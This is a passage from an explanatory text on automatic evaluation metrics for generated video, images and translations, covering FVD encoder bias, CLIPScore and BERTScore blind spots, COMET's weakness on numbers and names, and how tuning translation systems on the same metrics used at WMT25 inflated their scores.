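The likely cause is I3D's training. To recognise someone playing the saxophone, a network only needs to find a saxophone, because no other action in the training set involves one. Ge and colleagues therefore tried VideoMAE-v2, an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of unlabelled videos. Warping raised the distance about five times as much with this encoder as with I3D. They also compared two smaller networks trained on the same videos, one by reconstruction and one with action labels, and concluded that the difference came mainly from the training task.

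### Lowering FVD with videos that don't move

Ge and colleagues also adapted the resampling experiment that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used on FID. They generated 16,384 videos with each model, replaced every video with its first frame repeated 16 times, and then chose 2,048 of these frozen videos to minimise FVD. Because none of the frozen videos contained motion, choosing among them could not improve it.

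With I3D, selecting the videos lowered FVD by 32% to 55%. For DIGAN, a generator trained on videos of the sky, FVD was 157 for ordinary moving videos, 231 for randomly chosen frozen ones, and 116 for the selected frozen ones. Lower is better, so the selected frozen videos scored better than the moving ones. With a version of VideoMAE-v2 fine-tuned on videos that differ mainly in their motion, the selection lowered the distance by only 5% to 13%, and the frozen videos always scored far worse than the moving ones.

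The same bias affected a comparison of real generators. Two versions of StyleGAN-V produced 128-frame videos of the sky, one with natural motion and one whose motion collapsed into repeated patterns. The collapsed version had the better (lower) FVD, at 173 against 191. With the fine-tuned VideoMAE-v2 as the embedding model, the natural version scored better, at 333 against 617.

### Later work on video

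Lee and Kim repeated the flicker test in 2026 and split the distance by direction, as they did for FID. They identified the ten directions that moved most when they distorted the frames and the ten that moved most when they added flicker. For flickering videos with motion blur, the distortion directions accounted for 66% of the distance with I3D and the flicker directions for 27%. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The two groups overlap, so the sum of their shares may not be meaningful. On videos from a real generator, ModelScope, the share for appearance was again about twice the share for flicker with I3D, while the two were equal with VideoMAE-v2.

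Several replacements for FVD change the encoder. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) proposed JEDi, which uses an encoder trained without labels and a kernel distance like the one in CMMD. JEDi needed only 16% as many videos as FVD for a stable reading and improved agreement with human raters by 34% on average. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), which generates videos of car crashes, reports both metrics.

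*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) embeds only the paths of points tracked through a video. This prevents good frames from being mistaken for good motion, but the encoder can't detect wrong colours, so a developer would need a second metric for appearance.

A metric focused on motion can also be too noisy to use. *GEOPHYS* (2026) compared seven methods of selecting generated videos on 198 test scenes. The methods' scores on FVMD, a Fréchet distance for motion, spanned 44 points, but the standard errors were 30 to 47. FVD's standard errors were small enough to rank the methods.

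Researchers continue to report FVD even when they distrust it. *MAD* (2026), a paper on generating driving videos, gives FVDs of 64.4 for an existing model and 92.8 for its own version, and notes that such scores do not strictly follow human preference. That caveat helps excuse its own version's worse score, but it is consistent with the controlled tests.

### A protocol for testing an encoder

All these experiments damage one property at a time and check whether the metric changes. A developer can do the same before trusting a score. Suppose the developer is evaluating a generator of short sound scenes, such as footsteps followed by a closing door.

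1. Split 4,000 real clips at random into a reference set and a test set of 2,000 each. The distance between them is the baseline, because even two sets of real clips rarely score exactly 0.
2. Choose the faults that matter, here hiss and events in the wrong order. Apply each to the test set separately, at three levels. Start with mild damage, since severe damage can hide differences. In Lee and Kim's test with I3D and motion blur, flicker raised FVD by 41% at the mildest level of distortion and by only 7% at the harshest.
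3. Add a change that listeners consider harmless, such as raising the pitch by one semitone.
4. Have a few people confirm that the levels sound progressively worse, and use a separate measure to check that nothing else changed, as Ge and colleagues did with FID.
5. Compute the distance with each candidate encoder, keeping the number of clips fixed. Repeat with resampled clips to estimate the random variation.

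Two imaginary encoders might give these results:

| Change to the test set | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Hiss: faint, moderate, loud | 0.5, 1.1, 2.4 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.1 |
| Shuffling: slight, moderate, heavy | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 4.5, 7.0, 11.0 |
| Pitch up one semitone | 0.9 | 3.0 |

If repeated measurements vary by about 0.1, encoder A detects hiss but not shuffling, and B detects shuffling but not hiss. The harmless pitch change also raises A's distance more than faint hiss does, so a small difference between two generators on A could come from pitch alone. The developer should report the two distances separately, because B's larger numbers would dominate an average. Before relying on the distances to rank generators, the developer should compare their rankings with listeners' choices on a sample of real outputs, which often combine several faults.

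## Similarity scores for single outputs: CLIPScore and BERTScore

CLIPScore and BERTScore each score a single output, whereas a Fréchet distance is computed over a whole set and can't be used to identify which picture or caption in it is wrong. CLIPScore compares an image with a text, and BERTScore compares a text with a reference text, usually written by a person.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed the metric for grading machine-written image captions. For an image embedding v and a caption embedding c,

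CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0).

Apart from the rescaling, this is the CLIP score that LAION used to filter its data. The cosines usually lay between 0 and about 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 spreads them over roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75. (Papers on image generation often report 100 times the cosine instead.)

CLIPScore doesn't need human-written reference captions, whereas older caption metrics need several for each image. On a set of captions that experts graded from 1 to 4, CLIPScore's rank correlation with the grades was 0.51. SPICE, an older metric, reached 0.45 and BERTScore 0.39, although both used four or five reference captions for each image.

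CLIPScore is best at catching large errors. Hessel and colleagues used it to choose the better of two human-written captions, and it was right 99.3% of the time when one caption was wrong for the image. When both were correct, it agreed with the majority of raters only 56.5% of the time, while choosing by caption length alone agreed 51.7% of the time. When one caption had a single noun swapped, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", CLIPScore was right 87.2% of the time.

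Developers now also use CLIPScore to check whether a generated image matches its prompt. *EMoE* (2025) describes it as widely used for this purpose despite its known biases. Researchers still use it for captions. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it to grade descriptions of traffic scenes, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) evaluates it on captions in several languages.

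CLIPScore is a poor guide to which image generator people like best. In Koo and colleagues' PartiPrompts test, it agreed with people on three of the six pairs of generators, no better than guessing. On COCO prompts, it ranked FLUX.1 [dev], the generator people liked best, last of nine. On HPDv2, it agreed with people on only 15.6% of pairs, but the cosines there were about half as large as in the other two tests, so they may have been computed incorrectly. People's votes also reflect how attractive an image is, which CLIPScore isn't meant to measure.

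### Matching words with BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. In their example, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore compares a candidate text with a reference text, using an embedding for each token from a language model such as BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words. It matches each token with the token in the other text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to its own. Recall (R) is the average of these similarities over the reference's tokens, and precision (P) is the average over the candidate's tokens. The final score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

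Suppose the reference is "dogs can swim", the candidate is "dogs swim well", and the cosines are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Reference token | dogs | swim | well |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| can | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| swim | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.54 |

Averaging the highest value in each row gives a recall of (0.94 + 0.66 + 0.93)/3 = 0.84. Averaging the highest value in each column gives a precision of (0.94 + 0.93 + 0.55)/3 = 0.81, so F1 is 0.82. The candidate's "swim" is the best match for both "can" and "swim" in the reference, which the method allows.

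If the words in the candidate "dogs cannot swim" have similarities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.93 to their matches in the reference, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.91. This candidate contradicts the reference but scores higher than the one that agrees with it, because "cannot" has a similar embedding to "can".

BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of random sentence pairs. With b = 0.7, a score of 0.91 becomes 0.70. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but does not change which of two candidates scores higher.

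Recent papers use BERTScore to grade free-form answers from language models. *BioPars* (2025) applied it to a Persian biomedical model, and *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025) used it to grade advice on air quality during the Los Angeles wildfires. Translation researchers also use COMET, a metric trained on human ratings.

### One wrong word among many

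A single error lowers BERTScore's average token similarity less in a longer text. Suppose a 20-token sentence has one wrong number whose best match has a similarity of 0.60, while the other 19 tokens match at 0.98. The average is 0.961. In a 100-token text with the same single error, it would be 0.976. A correct paraphrase whose tokens all match at 0.92 scores 0.92, lower than either text with the error.

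Antonyms and numbers are likely to cause this problem because BERT learned by predicting hidden words from their context. "Prices rose" and "prices fell" fit many of the same contexts, as do "40 patients" and "400 patients", so this training is likely to give the alternatives similar embeddings.

BERTScore has an optional weighting that gives rare words more influence. Each word's weight is the negative natural log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. In a set of 1,000 references, a name that occurs in one has a weight of 6.9, and a word that occurs in 100 has a weight of 2.3. This helps the score reflect errors in names and unusual numbers, but it makes errors with "not" count for less because "not" is common.

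In the swapped-noun test of Hessel and colleagues, BERTScore gave the correct caption a higher score 88.6% of the time with one reference and 92.1% with four, so it does respond to a single wrong noun. But the two captions in each pair were otherwise identical, so the test didn't compare a wrong caption worded like the reference with a correct one worded differently. Sentence encoders fail that comparison fairly often when the wrong text is a negation, as described earlier, and they also handle numbers poorly. Unlike BERTScore, they produce one embedding per sentence, so these failures are only indirect evidence about BERTScore.

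Social bias could affect BERTScore through the same cosines. If the reference is "the doctor smiled" and the encoder places "doctor" closer to "man" than to "woman", then "the man smiled" will score higher than "the woman smiled", although the reference doesn't specify the doctor's gender.

### Images that CLIP rates as nearly identical

CLIPScore can't detect a visual difference that CLIP's image encoder misses. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues found such differences automatically by comparing images from ImageNet and a LAION collection. They kept pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with CLIP but below 0.6 with DINOv2, and called them *CLIP-blind pairs*.

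They then looked for the difference between the images in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions, and it tests multimodal models that answer questions about images. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Of the multimodal models tested in late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above 25% on pairs, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

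GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine visual patterns: orientation, the presence of a particular feature, state or condition, number, relative position, colour, physical structure, printed text and viewpoint. Tong and colleagues made a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs for each pattern. It tests CLIP-type encoders directly on matching two images with two descriptions. The table shows the share of pairs matched correctly for five of the patterns and for all nine.

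| Encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Orientation | Number | Printed text | Colour | State | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 75.5% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| EVA02, 5 billion parameters | 82.0% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DFN, 1 billion parameters | 83.4% | 20.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 39.3% |

Each pair accounts for 6.7 points of a pattern's score, so small differences mean little. Still, the researchers found that larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two patterns, colour and state.

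OpenAI's encoder scored low partly because the researchers used it to find the test pairs. This may also explain why it did so badly on printed text, which usually has a strong effect on CLIP. The other encoders' scores are better evidence of a general weakness. The method can't find differences that CLIP and DINOv2 both miss, so the list of nine patterns is incomplete.

Further training has had mixed success. *un²CLIP* (2025), which uses an image generator to improve the encoder, significantly outperformed the original CLIP models on MMVP-VLM. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) reached 24.2% by training the large OpenAI model further with a different method.

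### Whether multimodal models inherit the blind spots

Many multimodal models feed the output of a CLIP encoder into a language model. Two of them, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. These correlations are suggestive, but they are based on only nine patterns.

Tong and colleagues also replaced 75% of the CLIP features in LLaVA with DINOv2 features. This raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 18.7%, but lowered its instruction-following score from 81.8 to 75.8. Interleaving the features of both encoders raised the MMVP score to 16.7% without lowering the instruction-following score. In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving raised the MMVP score from 24.7% to 28.0%.

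These gains are less convincing than they look. A model that always answers "left" gets half the single questions right but no pairs, while one that guesses at random gets 25% of pairs. The rise from 5.5% to 18.7% could therefore be due solely to the model varying its answers more. The 28.0% score is close enough to 25% that random guessing could produce it, and the researchers had used DINOv2 to choose the pairs.

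Later models do much better. Wizwand's *vision understanding* leaderboard lists GPT-5, from 2025, at 86.33% on MMVP. This score may count single questions, since it matches 259 of the 300 questions but no whole number of the 150 pairs. If so, GPT-5 got both questions right in 109 to 129 pairs, or 73% to 86%. People got 95.7% of pairs right.

Leaving out CLIP isn't enough by itself. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), a small research model with an image encoder trained from scratch scored 55.3% on MMVP, and another with no separate encoder scored 51.7%. These scores also appear to be for single questions, where guessing gives 50%, so neither model clearly did better than chance. Larger models still make mistakes on newer tests. On three groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 66% and 84%, and GPT-5.4 between 58% and 79%.

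### Word order and relations between objects

CLIP's text encoder also has trouble registering how words combine. Tristan Thrush and colleagues designed the Winoground benchmark in 2022 to test models for this weakness. Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues later studied the same problem, and Tong and colleagues summarise the finding as CLIP treating a text as a bag of words. Contrastive training probably does little to correct this. A random batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the words alone are usually enough to find the right caption.

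Winoground has three scores. The text score is the share of items in which each image is more similar to its own caption than to the other caption. The image score is the share in which each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other image. The group score requires both, so the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four similarities. With random similarities, the text and image scores would each average 25%. The group score would average 1/6, or 16.7%, because each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the top two.

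Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, report results for several metrics:

| Metric | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random similarities | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIPScore | 27.8% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| PickScore | 23.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| VQAScore | 60.0% | 57.5% | 46.0% |

CLIPScore's image score is well below chance, as one would expect if word order barely changes the text embedding. If the two captions have almost the same embedding, the image that scores higher with one will usually score higher with the other too, and the item fails.

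### Typical images with a wrong detail

Roy and colleagues tested another source of error, which they call prototypicality bias. It occurs when a metric scores a typical but wrong image at least as high as a correct but less typical one. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The wrong image shows a cat, which is a more typical animal, but the branch is wrong.

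To make such pairs, the researchers had language models write a neutral prompt and two descriptions, one for each image. The wrong description changed one detail, such as a number, a colour or a position. Three image generators drew the descriptions, and two multimodal models checked each image against its description. This left 45,400 pairs. Six people judged 900 of them, and the table shows how often each scorer favoured the correct image on that subset.

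| Scorer | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human judges | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B as judge | 27% | 38% | 32% |

CLIPScore was wrong on 68% to 75% of the pairs. If it had only missed the wrong detail, it would have been wrong about half the time. To do worse than that, it must also have responded to an irrelevant difference within the pairs. CLIP barely registers the number of branches, but it scores a cat as a better match for the word "animal" than a cockroach is. PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated images, had much the same problem.

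The study uses pictures of people to test for social stereotypes. If a prompt asks for a wealthy person, the correct image might show a Nigerian, and the incorrect one an American with the wrong number of books. For a prompt about a poor person, the nationalities are swapped. CLIPScore favoured the stereotyped image in 72% of these pairs, even though that image contained an error.

The figures for GPT-5 and Qwen are harder to interpret. Each judge rated one image at a time on a four-point scale, and the researchers counted a tie as a failure. Ties must be fairly common on such a coarse scale, so GPT-5's 54% on objects doesn't mean that it rated the wrong image higher in the other 46%.

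### Replacing similarity with a model judge

Developers often respond to all these failures by asking a model to judge the output instead of comparing embeddings. VQAScore, for example, is the probability a multimodal model assigns to the answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the text describes. Other developers ask a general model such as GPT-5 for a rating.

This removes much of the word-order error. VQAScore's group score on Winoground was 46.0%, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore. The version that Roy and colleagues tested runs on CLIP-FlanT5, which combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model, so a better image encoder probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The language model processes the whole prompt together with the image features, instead of first reducing the prompt to one vector.

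A language model processes both texts in full, so it should also judge negations and numbers better than BERTScore does. In the search for leaked test questions described earlier, GPT-4 reliably sorted pairs that no single similarity threshold could sort. But GPT-4 only had to decide whether two questions were the same, which is easier than grading a long answer.

A judge can't recover a visual detail that its image encoder has discarded, such as which way a dog is facing, and a better prompt won't help. The loss may be smaller than the CLIP-blind pairs suggest, because multimodal models usually receive many vectors per image. LLaVA receives 256, one for each patch, and some of these may retain a detail that is missing from the single embedding CLIPScore uses. The extra vectors don't guarantee a correct answer, since LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7% on MMVP.

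Typicality also remains a problem. VQAScore judged about half of the pairs in the prototypicality test correctly, far fewer than people did. GPT-5 did little better, although its score on MMVP suggests that it detects most simple visual details. GPT-5's encoder isn't public, so we can't tell from these results whether its errors came from the image features, the language model or the coarse rating scale.

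Training a judge on the known failure can help, but it makes the test less informative. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B on 12,000 of their own examples and called the result ProtoScore. It was right on 91% to 98% of the test pairs, more often than the human majority. But the correct image in this benchmark is always the less typical one, so a model could pass by favouring unusual animals and objects. ProtoScore's group score of 64.2% on Winoground suggests it learned more than that. On a third benchmark, which uses human ratings of image–text pairs, it agreed with people less often than VQAScore (68.4% compared with 71.2%).

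Judges are also slower. Scoring 1,800 image–text pairs took about 5 minutes with CLIPScore, 10 with VQAScore and 329 with GPT-5. A developer with millions of images could use CLIPScore to remove those that plainly don't match their prompts, then use the judge to check details such as number and position in the rest. A lenient CLIPScore threshold would be safer, because a strict one could discard correct but unusual images before the judge checks them.

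## Translation metrics and the systems tuned to them

Translation researchers have held annual contests for two decades, and human raters have scored many of the entries. Developers can use those ratings to train a metric to predict human judgment, whereas BERTScore relies on plain similarity. COMET is the best-known of these trained metrics. Developers also use COMET and similar metrics to select training data, choose among candidate translations and reward a system during training, so if a metric misses a type of error, the resulting translations can contain it.

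### How COMET scores a translation

COMET takes a source sentence, its translation and a reference translation. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder that some text filters also use, turns each one into an embedding. COMET joins the embeddings into a single vector, and a small trained layer converts that vector into a predicted human rating.

COMET can therefore learn which differences matter to raters, and it can check a translation against the source as well as the reference. But the final layer receives only the embeddings, so it can easily miss a change that barely affects them, such as "1970" to "1980".

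CometKiwi is a version of COMET that needs no reference translation, and xCOMET is a newer, larger version. Google's MetricX and BLEURT are also neural networks trained on human ratings. BLEU and chrF are much simpler metrics that count shared word sequences and shared character sequences, respectively.

### Choosing among candidates

A translation system can produce many translations of one sentence. The usual method, beam search, looks for the one that the system considers most probable. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples a pool of candidates and picks the one most similar, on average, to the rest. The score of a candidate h is

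score(h) = (1/n) Σ u(x, h, s),

where x is the source sentence, u is the metric, and the sum runs over the n candidates s, each of which takes a turn as the reference.

Suppose a system produces three translations of a German sentence about a musician who left a band in 1970. The similarities below are invented, and each average excludes the candidate's comparison with itself.

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
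|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Green quit the band in 1970 | – | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| B: Green left the group in 1970 | 0.80 | – | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| C: Green left the band in 1980 | 0.92 | 0.88 | – | 0.90 |

C wins even though its year is wrong and the other two candidates have the right one. It scores highest because it shares "band" with A and "left" with B, and a different year barely lowers the score. If the metric subtracted 0.20 whenever two candidates gave different years, the averages for A, B and C would be 0.76, 0.74 and 0.70, and A would win.

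### Wrong numbers and names

The example is based on a real case in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022), which used this method to search for COMET's blind spots. For a similar sentence, MBR decoding chose a translation with the year 1970 when it used chrF++, a variant of chrF, and one with 1980 when it used COMET.

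They trained one translation system for each direction between German and English and sampled 100 candidates for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They measured how well numbers in the chosen translations matched the source and how well people's names matched the reference. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The 2020 version of COMET predicts overall quality ratings, and the 2021 version predicts scores based on marked errors.

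| Method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| MBR with retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

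Some number mismatches are harmless, such as "3 pm" for "15:00", so the researchers checked them by hand. Real errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. On names, the 2020 COMET did about as well as BLEU from German to English, and its weakness was clear only from English to German.

To measure the weakness directly, Amrhein and Sennrich altered one detail at a time in a correct translation and recorded how far its average COMET score fell. Changes to numbers lowered it by 0.037, changes to names by 0.068, and changes to ordinary nouns by 0.232. Many of the noun changes were misspellings, which are easy to notice, but replacing whole words gave the same pattern. In German-to-English translation, replacing a noun lowered the score by 0.320, compared with 0.064 for a number.

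Replacing the reference with a second correct human translation changed the score by 0.111 on average, in either direction. A harmless rewording can therefore easily change the score more than a wrong number does. An earlier test had found COMET fairly reliable on numbers because it compared a correct translation with a copy in which only the numbers differed, so no other difference could affect the score.

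The researchers then tried to fix the problem by retraining COMET. They added about 61,000 translations with altered numbers and names to the 640,000 rated ones, and lowered the ratings of the altered copies. Even with the largest penalty, COMET's scores still changed much less for an altered digit than for an altered letter in a noun. The last row of the table shows that retraining helped in every column, but the retrained metric still did worse than both BLEU and chrF++ from English to German. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa learns very similar embeddings for different numbers and rare names before COMET's own training begins, and that later training can't easily separate them.

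These results cover two old versions of COMET and one pair of languages. Beam search made the fewest errors in numbers, so a developer who uses COMET only to grade ordinary output will run into this weakness less often. The weakness matters more when a program searches many candidate translations for the one with the highest COMET score.

### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) defines *metric interference* as the use of the same or a related metric both to tune a system and to evaluate it. This is a case of Goodhart's law. The paper studies two ways it arises, the first being the choice of training data.

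They drew 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million translated sentence pairs, either at random or by taking the pairs rated best by CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX, all used without reference translations. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on each selection. The table shows results for English–Chinese. Lower is better for MetricX and higher is better for the rest.

| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX |
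|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 24.36 | 76.78 | 67.79 | 70.19 | 3.78 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 72.99 | 74.35 | 2.86 |
| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 68.54 | 75.27 | 2.97 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 72.08 | 74.85 | 2.66 |

Filtering helped, since almost every score was better than with randomly drawn data. But on each metric, the best score went to the model whose training data had been filtered with that metric. The scores therefore don't show which of the three filters is best, because a developer would pick the xCOMET filter if they evaluated with xCOMET and the MetricX filter if they evaluated with MetricX.

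Pombal and colleagues ran the decoding experiment with Tower-v2, a translation model with 7 billion parameters. They compared greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, with MBR decoding over 20 candidates.

| English–Chinese decoding | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 43.97 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
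| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Decoding with COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, while chrF fell by 3.48 and BLEU by 4.25. Under a published rule of thumb, an ordinary COMET gain of that size means people would prefer the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. Pombal and colleagues think that figure is an overestimate here because of interference from using COMET for both decoding and scoring.

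The drop in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. MetricX improved, and earlier studies had found that people often prefer MBR translations. The improvement may be real but smaller than COMET indicates.

### Distorted scores on related metrics

The usual precaution is to tune on one metric and evaluate on another. To test it, Pombal and colleagues compared scores translation by translation. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion-parameter one, without using any metric, COMET and chrF agreed on whether a translation had improved in more than 70% of cases. When they kept the small model and added COMET decoding, the two metrics agreed in about 63% of cases and disagreed in about a third. Translations whose chrF score did not change still gained almost 2 COMET points on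 average.

Decoding with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly. The two metrics have similar designs and training data, and their scores for individual translations correlate at 0.75. A related metric may therefore miss the same errors as the one used for tuning.

The researchers also found the distortion when they compared COMET scores with human scores. Using English–Chinese ratings from the 2024 contest, they compared Tower and GPT-4 separately with four systems that had not used COMET. Tower had used COMET in decoding. For the same difference in human scores, Tower's advantage in COMET scores was larger than GPT-4's.

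Language models used as judges had the same problem. When Prometheus 2, a model trained to grade text, chose among candidate Chinese–English translations, the average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

### Correcting the scores with MintAdjust

Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction, MintAdjust, that needs no human ratings. It trains a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on translations that no metric has influenced, to predict their COMET scores from several other metrics. For a tuned system, it replaces the COMET score with this prediction. For example, if translations with a chrF of 40 and a MetricX of 1.3 usually score 87 on COMET, and a tuned translation with the same two scores gets 89, MintAdjust replaces the 89 with 87.

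They tested it on the 2024 contest, in which Tower with COMET decoding had come first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics but not by human ratings. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy, which measures how closely a metric agrees with human raters about which of two systems is better and how certain the difference is. A perfect score is 1. Every comparison involves Tower.

| Metric | All systems | Strongest systems only |
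|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| Average of several metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust was practically no better than plain COMET over all systems and slightly better among the strongest. A variant trained on translations from all the other systems, using only metrics that need a reference, reached 0.866. But that was the best of 18 variants on the same test data, so some of the gain may be luck. xCOMET and MetricX did no better than COMET, even though Tower had been tuned on COMET, so switching to either of them would not have helped the organisers.

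### How WMT25 ranked systems automatically

The same thing happened on a larger scale a year later at the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT25), which evaluated 60 systems, 36 of them entered by participants. The organisers couldn't afford to have people judge them all, so they used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 per language pair for human evaluation.

For most of the language pairs that people also judged, AutoRank combined five scores. Three came from trained metrics: CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX. The other two came from language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which graded each translation without a reference, using a set of instructions called GEMBA-ESA. For pairs without a human reference translation, the organisers left out CometKiwi. Because the scores have different scales, they converted each one to

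z = (score − median) / (best score − 25th percentile).

If the median is 0.55, the best score 0.65 and the 25th percentile 0.45, a system that scores 0.60 gets z = (0.60 − 0.55)/(0.65 − 0.45) = 0.25. Dividing by the gap between the best score and the 25th percentile keeps one terrible system from making the others' z values nearly equal. The organisers then averaged the z values and rescaled the result so that the best system got 1. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, because nobody had established that the trained metrics work for those languages.

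Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent, came first in 30 of 31 language pairs in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). Kocmi and colleagues warned that some participants had tuned their systems to the metrics used in the ranking. They had hoped that combining several metrics would reduce the problem, but noted that trained metrics often agree with one another and that some teams had also used GEMBA-ESA as a reward.

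### What Shy-hunyuan-MT trained on

The team's own paper confirms the overlap. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe ordinary training on translations followed by reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 0.2 × BLEU + 0.4 × xCOMET + 0.4 × DeepSeek,

where the last term is a grade from the language model DeepSeek-V3. For each source sentence, the model generates several translations, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, a translation can lose almost 0.2 on BLEU and still earn a higher reward by gaining 0.1 on xCOMET.

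The team then generated five candidates for each source text and trained a second model, with the same reward, to select one or combine them into a new translation. Tuning on metrics was not unusual. Eleven of the 36 teams reported using MBR decoding, and other researchers had already trained models directly on such metrics. *R1-T1* (2025) used COMET as a reward, and *SSR-Zero* (2025), whose methods the Tencent team also used, added COMET to a reward based on the model's grades of its own translations. *ExTrans* (2025) reports that removing CometKiwi from its reward cut the CometKiwi score from 74.23 to 60.32. It presents this as support for the reward, but interference alone could produce such a drop.

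Tencent's reward partly overlapped with AutoRank. According to the organisers, Tencent used the largest version of xCOMET, along with GEMBA instructions for DeepSeek-V3. AutoRank used a smaller xCOMET and a version of GEMBA with two other language models. The reward did not include CometKiwi or MetricX.

### The human scores

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. For the last two pairs in the table, the score is a sum of error penalties, and 0 is best. A rank such as 2–4 means the statistical test could not distinguish the system from its neighbours. The ranking includes professional translations alongside the systems.

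| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT (rank) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (rank) | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 78.7 (1–4) | 79.4 (1–4) | – |
| English–Chinese | 88.2 (2–4) | 83.8 (6–11) | 82.1 |
| English–Czech | 87.1 (2) | 88.7 (1) | 84.5 |
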